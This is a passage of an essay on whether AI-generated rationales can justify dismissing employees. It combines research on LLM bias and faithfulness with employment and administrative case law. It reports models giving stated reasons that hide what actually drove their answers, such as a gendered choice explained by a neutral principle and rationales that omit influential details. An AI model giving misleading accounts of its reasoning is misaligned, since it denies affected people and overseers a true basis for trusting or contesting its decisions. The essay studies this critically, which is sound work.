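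Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, found a gap in the other direction. They made twelve versions of each of 2,484 résumés and asked five fairly old models to estimate a salary. Every model gave the male versions higher estimates, by about 1% to 3%. The two studies used different tasks and models, so they don't contradict each other, but an employer can't assume it knows which sex its own model favors.

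Keita and colleagues also found that the rationales for women contained more adjectives suggesting warmth, and those for men more suggesting drive and competence. This was mostly because the researchers had put words such as "empathetic" into the female versions and "decisive" into the male ones, and the rationales repeated them. A language model can likewise copy other people's judgements from the file into a rationale. If a supervisor once wrote "evasive" in the clerk's call notes, the summary may repeat the word as if the evidence had established it.

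Someone who tests a model by hand will check only the details they already suspect of influencing its decisions. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) automates the testing of models that decide on interviews, loans and university places. Its method reports any factor that significantly changes a model's decisions but does not appear in its stated reasons.

Most of this research on employment concerns hiring. *Unveiling Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2024) comes closer to discipline because it examines teacher evaluations written by language models. It cites research on reviews by human managers, which found that women more often received vague praise and needless remarks that cast doubt on them, such as comments on how settled their private lives were. A model trained on such reviews could reproduce the pattern.

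The hiring results should apply to discipline best when the evidence is ambiguous. Recruiters often choose between people who could all do the job, so a small preference can decide the outcome. Similarly, a clerk's name could change a model's conclusion if the file contains only 41 refunds that might be innocent, but is unlikely to if the bank has traced a customer's refund to the clerk's own account.

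### Where written reasons help

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) provides part of the case for taking a model's stated reasons seriously. It argues that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in a similar case. In one of its tasks, a model reads an employee's age, sex, department, pay and overtime, predicts whether the employee will leave soon, and explains why. Other models then predict its answer for a slightly different employee, first without the explanation and then with it.

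Explanations from all 18 models that they tested, including GPT-5.2 and members of the Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, improved the predictions. To compare models, they calculated

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

which is the share of the wrong predictions that the explanation put right. If observers are right 80% of the time without an explanation and 86% with one, the gain is 0.06 / 0.20, or 30%. The real gains ran from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanation also helped slightly more than one that a different model wrote for the same answer, even when the other model was stronger. That is some evidence against the view that models have no insight into themselves, though the advantage was only two to four percentage points.

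Between 5% and 15% of explanations were so misleading that all the observers predicted the model's behavior wrongly. The rate was 7.7% for GPT-5.2 and 6.4% for Claude Opus 4.5. In one case GPT-5.2 let a car hit four men rather than swerve into four women, and its stated reason was a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, it swerved. If a rate of 7% carried over to a company with 200 flagged clerks, about 14 would have a misleading rationale. Disciplinary hearings need every case to be safe, and Mayne and colleagues warn that their measure describes the average case and may not give enough assurance in such settings.

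They found little sign that the models were concealing prejudice. When models predicted people's incomes, changing a person's sex or race did not make a misleading explanation more likely, but changing their education or occupation did. They conclude that the explanations mislead mostly because models struggle to describe complicated judgements. Karvonen and Marks' results suggest a worse problem in hiring. Both findings may be right, because predicting a stranger's income does not involve choosing between people under a warning about discrimination.

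Planted hints still seem to be a usable method, though Mayne and colleagues think they are becoming obsolete because newer models increasingly ignore them. Qwen3.5-27B, among the newest models in Young's study, switched to the hinted answer in 44.6% of trials.

Written reasoning seems more trustworthy when the model needs it to get the answer. Karvonen and Marks suggest that a hard problem forces a model to work through the steps, while screening a résumé is easy enough that the model can decide first and then write reasons to fit. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) tests this by planting errors in a chain of thought and checking whether they make the rest go wrong. It argues that a task's difficulty affects how much the written steps determine the answer.

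The clerk's file involves both kinds of task. To find the card that received the most refunds among thousands of entries, a model has to count, so its written tally is probably a fair record of how it reached 41. Judging whether 41 refunds look like theft takes no calculation, so a model can answer at once and then write a paragraph supporting that answer. Unfortunately, the manager needs the least help with the tally, because anyone can check it against the records.

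An employer cannot look up how faithfully its chosen model's stated reasons reflect its real ones. According to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), no leading developer reports a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests. Anthropic and OpenAI publish some results, but they measure faithfulness and report it differently. Google DeepMind has published research on the subject but does not systematically include such tests in its safety reports.

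### Rerunning the clerk's summary

But the call centre can test the model on the clerk's own file. Suppose it had asked the model to end the summary by stating whether the refunds look fraudulent, and the model wrote that they do, citing the 41 refunds and the late hours. The file also contained the clerk's name, the score of 86 and the old warning for lateness, and the clerk suspects that one of these influenced the conclusion.

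A single second summary would settle nothing, since it might differ from the first anyway. *From Plausible to Actionable* likewise objects to treating one run as conclusive evidence of faithfulness. The company should instead run the original file many times, then run it equally often with one detail changed. The results might look like this:

| Version of the file | Summaries out of 100 that call the refunds fraudulent | Summaries of the original file, out of 100, that cite the detail as a reason |
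|---|---|---|
| Original | 70 | |
| A name that suggests a different ethnic background | 67 | 0 |
| No score | 35 | 88 |
| No warning for lateness | 44 | 3 |

The score strongly affects the conclusion, and the summaries usually cite it, so on that point the rationale is accurate. The warning for lateness also affects the conclusion, even though lateness is not evidence of theft, but hardly any summary cites it. The clerk could not have found this omission by reading the summary.

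Whether the name matters is less clear. The difference between 70 and 67 could easily be chance. For two sets of *n* runs with shares *p* and *q*, the standard error of the difference is

√[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *q*(1 − *q*)/*n*]

which is about 6.6 percentage points here, and a difference of less than two standard errors is weak evidence of anything. The 26-point effect of the warning is nearly four standard errors. But 100 runs could also miss an effect of 12 points, and the largest gap that Karvonen and Marks found was bigger than that. With 1,000 runs of each version the standard error falls to about two points, and a 12-point effect would be obvious. An employer that reports "we changed the name and it made no difference" should therefore say how many times it tried.

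With some models, a small shift in the output can be detected without hundreds of runs. *Discrimination by LLMs* (2025) gave models texts in English and Dutch that were identical except for personal details, and asked for a one-word answer. Instead of counting replies, it measured the probability that the model gave to "yes" and to "no". This method works only if the provider discloses the probabilities, and it tests a one-word verdict, not the two-page summary.

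The same method can show why a summary left something out. Suppose the call notes record a woman from the hotel chain cancelling a block of rooms, and the summary omits the call. The clerk can find the omission by comparing the summary with the file, and reruns could then show whether the manager's request contributed to it. If 55 of 100 summaries mention the call when the request is neutral, but only 12 of 100 do when it begins "We think this clerk has been stealing", the manager's wording probably made the model more likely to omit the best evidence against that suspicion.

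Changing exactly one detail is hard. The company can delete the lateness warning cleanly, but if it deletes the clerk's sick leave, the gap in the shifts remains. Keita and colleagues point out that a new name may suggest a different income or education as well as a different ethnic background. Deleting the name may not hide ethnic background, since the models Karvonen and Marks tested also favoured applicants linked to historically Black colleges.

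If the test reveals that a detail had an improper influence, telling the model to disregard it may not help. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, found that such instructions fail to offset bias and occasionally make it worse. Decisions became fairer when a model could consult a copy of itself that had never received the information. A language model is easier to correct than a manager in this respect, because the call centre can remove the lateness warning and ask again, while a manager who has read the warning cannot decide as if they had not.

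Even a thorough test cannot show why the summary the manager read came out as it did, but it can estimate the chance that the clerk's old warning for lateness changed the conclusion. The model calls the refunds fraudulent in 70 of every 100 runs. If the warning never makes the model less suspicious, the model does so only because of the warning in 26 of those 70 runs, so the chance is 26 in 70, or about 37%.

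## Whether a model-written rationale can serve as the reasons for dismissal

Suppose the manager at the call centre agrees with the model's summary and copies its argument into the dismissal letter. The letter gives the 41 refunds as the reason, although the old warning for lateness may have made the model more likely to call them fraudulent. The company could reply that this doesn't matter, because the manager dismissed the clerk and the company therefore owes the clerk the manager's reasons, however a program came to suggest them.

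The longer argument behind this reply is that fairness requires reasons the decision-maker holds and stands behind. Judges have long signed opinions that young lawyers in their offices drafted, and managers sign letters from the personnel department. On this argument, it doesn't matter who wrote the words, so a manager who sincerely adopts a model's rationale has given the clerk proper reasons.

In *Anderson v. City of Bessemer City* (1985), a trial judge found that a city had refused a woman a job because of her sex, then asked her lawyer to draft the detailed findings. The US Supreme Court criticised judges who copy the winner's draft but still treated the findings as the judge's own. If a judge may adopt the words of a party that wants to win, it seems odd to forbid a manager to adopt those of a program with no stake in the outcome.

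But the judge had announced the result, with short reasons, before asking for the draft, and the city had a chance to object to the draft. A manager who relies on a model may take the decision itself from the model, not just the wording, as the judge did.

### Agreeing with a reason and acting on it

A manager can agree with a reason without having acted on it. Suppose a manager who dislikes a clerk dismisses them in the morning and asks a language model for reasons in the afternoon. The reply mentions 41 refunds to one card. The manager now sincerely believes the refunds justify the dismissal, but they played no part in the decision.

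The clerk can have a complaint even if the refunds justify dismissal, because an employer that suspects theft still has choices. It can believe the clerk's account, ask the hotel chain, or give a warning when the facts are unclear. If the manager would have made those allowances for a friend, the refunds were not the reason for the dismissal.

British law distinguishes the reasons an employer gives for a dismissal from its real reasons. Under the Employment Rights Act 1996, an employee who is entitled to written reasons for dismissal can complain to a tribunal that the reasons given are "inadequate or untrue". If the complaint succeeds, the tribunal can declare what the employer's real reasons were, and it must award two weeks' pay. The award is small, but the rule in effect requires the letter to report what moved the employer, and so to be faithful in the sense that earlier sections applied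 to explanations of models.

A manager also has to do more than sign a rationale to vouch for its reasons. In *Mr J Caird v British Telecommunications Plc* (2025), an employment tribunal in Scotland considered the dismissal of a BT customer service adviser. He had posted sarcastic messages about Islamophobia Awareness Month in a staff chat, and said that he was only questioning whether it needed a whole month. The disciplinary and appeal managers each wrote a rationale rejecting this explanation, but neither mentioned that one of his messages had explicitly referred to the length of the event. When the appeal manager had to look at that message while giving evidence, he "seemed somewhat surprised by the presence of it".

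The tribunal accepted that both managers genuinely believed he was guilty of some misconduct. He won anyway, because they had no reasonable grounds, had barely investigated, and had relied on matters outside the charges. Nothing in the judgment suggests that a program wrote either rationale. AI came into the case only because Microsoft's Copilot produced the appeal meeting notes from a transcript. The tribunal had the notes but not the transcript, and it didn't comment on this.

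If two people can sign detailed reasons without noticing the best evidence against those reasons, so can a manager who signs reasons written by a model. The argument that the manager has adopted the model's reasons is therefore incomplete. *Burchell* requires a sincere belief, but it also requires reasonable grounds and a reasonable investigation, and a manager cannot meet those two requirements just by agreeing with what the model wrote.

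### What a drafter may supply

The historical premise is correct that personnel staff write letters, agendas and scripts for managers. But tribunals have limited what staff may contribute, restricting their role in the verdict more than in the wording.

In *Ramphal v Department for Transport* (2015), a manager had to decide whether a security inspector had misused his expenses and hire cars. The manager's first draft accepted much of the inspector's explanation and proposed a final written warning. After months of exchanges with personnel staff, the favourable comments were gone and the manager dismissed him for gross misconduct. The Employment Appeal Tribunal held that personnel staff should advise on law and procedure, not on how guilty the employee is. It sent the case back because the tribunal below had not dealt properly with their influence.

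The same appeal tribunal accepted a fairly intrusive script in *Alom v The Financial Conduct Authority* (Irwin Mitchell, 2025). Personnel staff had written it for a manager hearing a charge that an employee had sent a threatening anonymous email. The script had the manager call the email one of the most unpleasant he had read and described one of the employee's answers as "evasive", a word that reappeared in the dismissal letter. The judges saw some merit in the complaint that such wording could influence the outcome, but they upheld the dismissal because the manager had answered questions about the script under oath and the tribunal believed he had not made up his mind beforehand.

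Together, the two cases allow a drafter to supply a manager's wording, even loaded wording, as long as the manager makes the judgment. By analogy, a manager who has decided on a warning should not ask a chatbot whether the draft is strong enough and end up dismissing the clerk as a result. Rhodes and Hornsey also compare relying on a model to improper influence by personnel staff.

The analogy is weak in one respect, because the staff in *Ramphal* were colleagues whom an inexperienced manager might find hard to refuse, while a chatbot has no authority over anyone. But in the experiments on human review, people followed biased recommendations that they themselves rated as poor, which suggests that a program can have much the same effect without having authority.

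If a personnel officer drafted the letter, the clerk's lawyer can also call the officer as a witness and ask why the letter mentions late-night refunds. A model asked the same question will write a new answer, which may have nothing to do with why it mentioned them. However, the system may have stored every request and reply, which would be a better record than a conversation in a corridor leaves.

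Whether the model's own reasoning matters therefore depends on whether the manager weighed the evidence. If the manager did, the letter should match the manager's reasoning, and it makes no difference how the model found the phrases. If the manager only accepted a verdict, any weighing took place inside the model. The clerk then needs an account of that weighing, and the evidence of unfaithful rationales suggests that a rationale may not provide one.

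### Reasons that come too late

A rationale can also fail because somebody wrote it after the decision. The classic American case is *SEC v. Chenery* (1943). The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, had stopped a utility company's managers from exchanging shares they bought during its reorganisation for shares in the new company. It relied on principles that judges had developed about the duties of company managers. The US Supreme Court found that those principles did not support the order. The Commission's lawyers offered another ground, based on its experience of reorganisations, but the Court refused to uphold the order on a ground the Commission had not relied on when it decided.

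The Commission then reconsidered the matter, reached the same result for its own reasons, and won when the case returned to the US Supreme Court in 1947. So an agency may change its reasons if it actually decides the matter again.

*Chenery* suggests that once the clerk complains, the company can't defend the dismissal by asking a model for better reasons, though it could reopen the case and let somebody decide it afresh. This is only an analogy, because no such rule binds a private call centre. *Chenery* governs courts reviewing federal agencies' decisions, and it rests on the idea that judges should not make a choice Congress gave to an agency.

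*Chenery* also does little to stop an agency from giving a false reason on time. An agency that issued a model's rationale with its decision would have stated its grounds when required. The US Supreme Court dealt with insincere reasons separately in *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), when it sent back a plan to add a citizenship question to the census because the official reason appeared contrived.

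In *W Devis & Sons Ltd v Atkins* (1977), the UK House of Lords held that an employer cannot make a dismissal fair by pointing to misconduct it discovered only afterwards, although the discovery may reduce the employee's compensation.

The Delaware Court of Chancery's *Fortis Advisors, LLC v. Krafton, Inc* (2026), a contract case, shows how such rules work when a chatbot is involved. Krafton, a South Korean games company, had bought the studio behind the game *Subnautica* for $500 million. It had promised the sellers up to $250 million more if the studio earned enough, and had agreed to dismiss the studio's three leaders only for cause. When forecasts showed that the game's sequel would trigger the payment, Krafton's chief executive asked ChatGPT for help. The chatbot's replies included a strategy to use if no deal was possible, and the judge found that Krafton followed most of it.

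Krafton's dismissal letters in July 2025 gave one reason, that the three intended to release the game too early. In court it dropped that reason and argued instead that two of them had more or less retired in secret and that all three had copied large amounts of company data. The judge held that an employer gives up a reason that it knew about at the time and left out of the letter. If it learns of misconduct only later, it has to show that the misconduct would have justified the dismissal on its own. Krafton had known about the reduced roles for weeks or longer, and the copying did not amount to the intentional dishonesty that the contract required for dismissal. The judge ordered Krafton to reinstate the studio's chief executive.

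As far as the judgment shows, ChatGPT did not write Krafton's reasons for dismissal, so the case doesn't settle whether a model may. But the court refused to let the employer look for reasons after the event, and with a language model a company could generate several defensible grounds for any dismissal in minutes.

### Reasons that hide another reason

In *Royal Mail Group Ltd v Jhuti* (2019), an employee told her line manager she suspected colleagues of breaking the rules on customer incentives. In response, the line manager built a false case that her work was poor. Another manager, who had no part in this, believed the evidence and dismissed her for poor performance. The UK Supreme Court held that where someone senior to the employee wants her dismissed for one reason and hides it behind an invented one, a tribunal must identify the real reason. The real reason was her report, so the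 dismissal was automatically unfair.

*Jhuti* undermines the claim that if a decision-maker sincerely adopts a reason, it is always the employer's reason. The second manager sincerely believed the reason she gave, but it still wasn't the employer's.

Suppose the clerk had reported a supervisor for breaking the law, and the supervisor asked the model for a summary of the file "showing the fraud". If the manager believed the summary, the case would closely resemble *Jhuti*, and the model would be only the supervisor's tool for building a false record.

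If the distortion came from the model, the analogy is much weaker. When an old warning for lateness makes the model more likely to write "fraudulent", nobody in the company has invented anything or wanted the clerk gone. The ruling depends on a person with a hidden purpose, and the justices expected such cases to be uncommon. The clerk would do better to argue under *Burchell* that the summary gave the manager no reasonable grounds, because that argument doesn't require attributing a motive to the model.

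### Four uses of the model

How these rules apply to the clerk depends on when the manager used the model and for what. This assumes that the clerk has enough service to claim unfair dismissal in Britain or, for *Loudermill*, that the call centre belongs to an American city and the clerk can be dismissed only for cause.

**A letter drafted after the decision.** The manager reads the refund records, hears the clerk's account, and asks the hotel chain about the 41 refunds. In this version the chain has no cancelled bookings for nine of them, and the clerk cannot explain those nine. The manager decides to dismiss for theft, gives the model that reason and asks it for a letter.

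This meets *Burchell*, because the belief, the grounds and the investigation all existed before the model drafted anything. It also meets *Loudermill* if the manager explained the evidence and listened before deciding, since that ruling is about what happens before dismissal. The remaining danger is that the model might add reasons the manager did not rely on, such as "a pattern of late-night refunds" or "previous conduct concerns". If the manager signs that draft, the clerk has a partly untrue letter and an argument like the one that succeeded in *Caird*, that the employer relied on things it had never charged. The manager can avoid this by deleting the added reasons before signing.

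A manager's reading the two-page summary before holding the hearing and deciding is not unfair in itself. In *Alom*, the manager never saw the transcripts of the investigator's interviews with the complainant. The employee did not have to see them because they had formed no part of the decision. He did have the two emails he was accused of sending and the investigator's report.

By the same logic, the clerk should see whatever the manager saw, which here is the summary. The outcome under *Burchell* again depends on whether the manager opened the file. If the two-page summary omits the hotel's call and the manager read nothing else, nobody has investigated the obvious explanation. A human investigator's report could have the same gap, but its author has usually spoken to people, and the manager can ask the investigator what was left out.

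*Loudermill* is easier to satisfy. A manager who gives the clerk the summary, explains that it is the evidence and lets the clerk respond has probably done what the US Supreme Court required, even if the summary is one-sided. The clerk can correct it at the hearing if they know what it leaves out.

Suppose the model writes "dismiss for gross misconduct" with three paragraphs of reasons, and the manager agrees and copies them out. The manager may sincerely believe the clerk is guilty, but has no reasonable grounds for that belief, because the recommendation is not evidence of theft and its reasons refer to records the manager didn't check. If a personnel officer had supplied the same verdict, *Ramphal* would count against the employer.

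The same recommendation would do no harm if the manager checked each reason against the records and asked the clerk to respond to the doubtful ones. But by then the manager would have made the decision without needing the recommendation.

In the American version, the answer depends on whether the manager was still open to a different decision at the hearing. The employer may have met the minimum on paper by giving notice, explaining the records and letting the clerk speak. But if the manager had already decided to follow the model, the hearing could not serve as the check against mistakes that *Loudermill* describes. This would be hard to prove without a record of what the manager asked the model and when.

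The manager dismisses the clerk because of the 86 and gives no reasons. When the clerk appeals, someone at the company asks the model to explain the decision, and it produces a page about card numbers, times and amounts.

This fails both tests. At the time of the dismissal the manager had a score but no investigation and no adequate grounds, and nothing written later can change what the manager knew then. The page also comes too late to satisfy *Loudermill*, even if every detail in it is accurate.

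A British employer could repair the damage with a real appeal. Under *Taylor v OCS Group* (2006), tribunals consider whether the disciplinary process was fair as a whole, so a new manager who opens the file, calls the hotel and hears the clerk can put right a bad first decision. That resembles what the Commission did after *Chenery*. An appeal can also make things worse. In *Caird*, the appeal manager revived an allegation that his colleague had dropped, and the tribunal counted this against BT.

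### Employers who pointed to the chatbot

No tribunal or court in Britain, Australia or the United States appears to have decided whether a manager may adopt a chatbot's finding of misconduct. In the published cases, a chatbot wrote the message and the employer tried to disown the words.

In 2024 Tim Houweling, a director of a Perth law firm, dismissed a legal assistant named O'Hurley by text message. *Legal assistant says he was fired in ChatGPT text message* (Neilson, 2024) reports that Houweling drafted the message with ChatGPT while frustrated that O'Hurley had not come to work. It accused O'Hurley of abandoning the workplace and told him the professional relationship was over. Houweling then learned that O'Hurley had a migraine, and the next day offered him a promotion. The firm later argued that the message had not ended O'Hurley's employment. Australia's Fair Work Commission held that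 it had, and that Houweling couldn't take the dismissal back without O'Hurley's consent. The ruling decided only that the claim could go ahead.

A year later the owner of a serviced apartment complex in Geelong emailed Hayley Lord, a housekeeping supervisor, that he had decided to remove her position. The hospitality industry's award, which sets binding minimum employment conditions, required him to consult her before deciding. CGLaw's *Dismissed by ChatGPT* reports that he blamed the wording on ChatGPT, which he had used because English was not his first language. The Commissioner rejected this explanation because the owner had confirmed the decision in later messages and in his evidence, and found the dismissal unfair. HRD's *Owner used ChatGPT to draft redundancy notice and blamed language barrier* notes that the reason for the redundancy was nonetheless valid. Lord received one week's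 pay, $1,162 before tax, because proper consultation would probably have kept her in the job for only another week.

A May 2026 ruling about grants seems to be the closest any court has come to judging a model-written rationale. Officials from the Department of Government Efficiency, a cost-cutting project of the Trump administration, used ChatGPT to find humanities grants related to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). They gave it short project descriptions and asked for a verdict with a brief explanation. One official testified that he had not defined DEI for ChatGPT and did not know how it interpreted the term, according to Techdirt (2026). The grants were worth more than $100 million, and the head of the grant-making agency signed the termination notices, according to Bloomberg Government's *Mass Termination of Humanities Grants Deemed Unlawful, Enjoined*.

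Judge Colleen McMahon held that the terminations were unlawful. The government had called ChatGPT an "intermediary step", but she found that officials had chosen the tool, written the prompts and set the test, and that nobody had meaningfully reviewed whether its rationales made sense, according to SDNY Blog. She also rejected the argument that ChatGPT was responsible for any viewpoint discrimination, calling it the government's "chosen instrument", as quoted in PBS News' *Judge finds Trump's DOGE-led cancellation of humanities grants unconstitutional*.

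The case was decided on free speech, equal protection and the officials' lack of authority, none of which would help a clerk at a private company. Its treatment of adoption is still useful. A signature made the government answerable for ChatGPT's reasons, as Houweling's text message made his firm answerable for its words, but neither the signature nor the text message made the reasons any better.

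### What the prompts would show

In most of these disputes, the court had some record of what the employer had asked the chatbot, but many employees will have no such record. BNN Bloomberg (2026) covers workers who face this difficulty in alleging that Meta used discriminatory AI tools to choose whom to lay off.

In a British tribunal, each side normally has to give the other its relevant documents. A document is anything that records information, so Rhodes and Hornsey think the term probably covers the prompts, the files the manager uploaded and the model's replies. Relevance is usually easy to show in a misconduct case, because the tribunal has to decide what the manager believed and why.

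The clerk will probably have to ask for the prompts. The law firm Lewis Silkin thinks most parties won't regard them as part of ordinary disclosure. The clerk would first ask the employer, then apply to the tribunal for an order, which it will grant if disclosure is necessary to deal with the case fairly. Busy tribunals tend to reject a "fishing expedition", so a request for "all use of AI" would probably fail, while a request for the prompts and replies that produced the letter of 3 March has a good chance. In *Alom*, the employee obtained the personnel department's script only after applying for an order, and Irwin Mitchell observes that its late appearance naturally made him suspicious.

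The employer may claim privilege, which protects confidential communications with lawyers and some preparation for litigation. A manager who asks a chatbot how to word a dismissal is not consulting a lawyer. Sidley's *Earnouts, AI, and Equitable Remedies* draws this lesson from *Krafton* for company executives generally. Another law firm, Addleshaw Goddard, reports that Britain's Upper Tribunal has treated uploading privileged material to a public chatbot as placing it in the public domain, which can permanently end the privilege. A closed system that the company controls carries less risk. How privilege applies to the prompts themselves is still largely untested.

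The tribunal could compare the prompts with the letter. If the manager uploaded only the score and the summary, a sentence in the letter about "a careful review of your refund records" may be false. If the manager asked for a dismissal letter the day before the hearing, the clerk's answers probably didn't affect the decision. If the manager wrote "we need to lose one person from the night shift" in the prompt, fraud may not be the real reason for the dismissal, and the employer has to prove the reason.

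The most damaging record might be an early reply that the manager ignored. Suppose the model first wrote that the refunds were inconclusive and that the card might belong to a business customer, and the manager then asked for "a firmer version". The company would have had the innocent explanation in writing before it dismissed the clerk, and could hardly call its investigation reasonable.

But a mismatch does not prove bad faith, because the manager may have known much more than they put in the prompt. Someone who spent two hours on the refund records might type only "write a letter dismissing this clerk for theft". In *Alom* the wording of the script looked bad, but the manager's evidence outweighed it. A perfect match also proves little, since a model given a conclusion will usually return it with supporting reasons. Rhodes and Hornsey therefore advise managers to put their own reasons,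 tied to the evidence, into the prompt. This protects an honest manager and would expose one who had no reasons.

Deleting the chats does not reliably keep their contents from a court. Krafton's chief executive admitted at trial that he had deleted relevant chats, but the court still had his message to a colleague complaining that ChatGPT had begun to answer that the payment would be difficult to cancel.

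The clerk's chats can be disclosed too. Lewis Silkin warns that a party who demands the other side's prompts should expect the same request in return, so a clerk who asked a chatbot to make the appeal "sound more convincing" may have to explain that. Australia has gone further. Since 20 October 2026, anyone who uses generative AI to prepare a document for a Fair Work Commission case has had to declare it, according to Dynamic Business' *AI helped a worker win a landmark case*. The rule applies to both sides, but only to documents prepared for the case. A worker must therefore declare using ChatGPT to write an unfair dismissal claim, but an employer apparently need not declare using it to write the dismissal letter.
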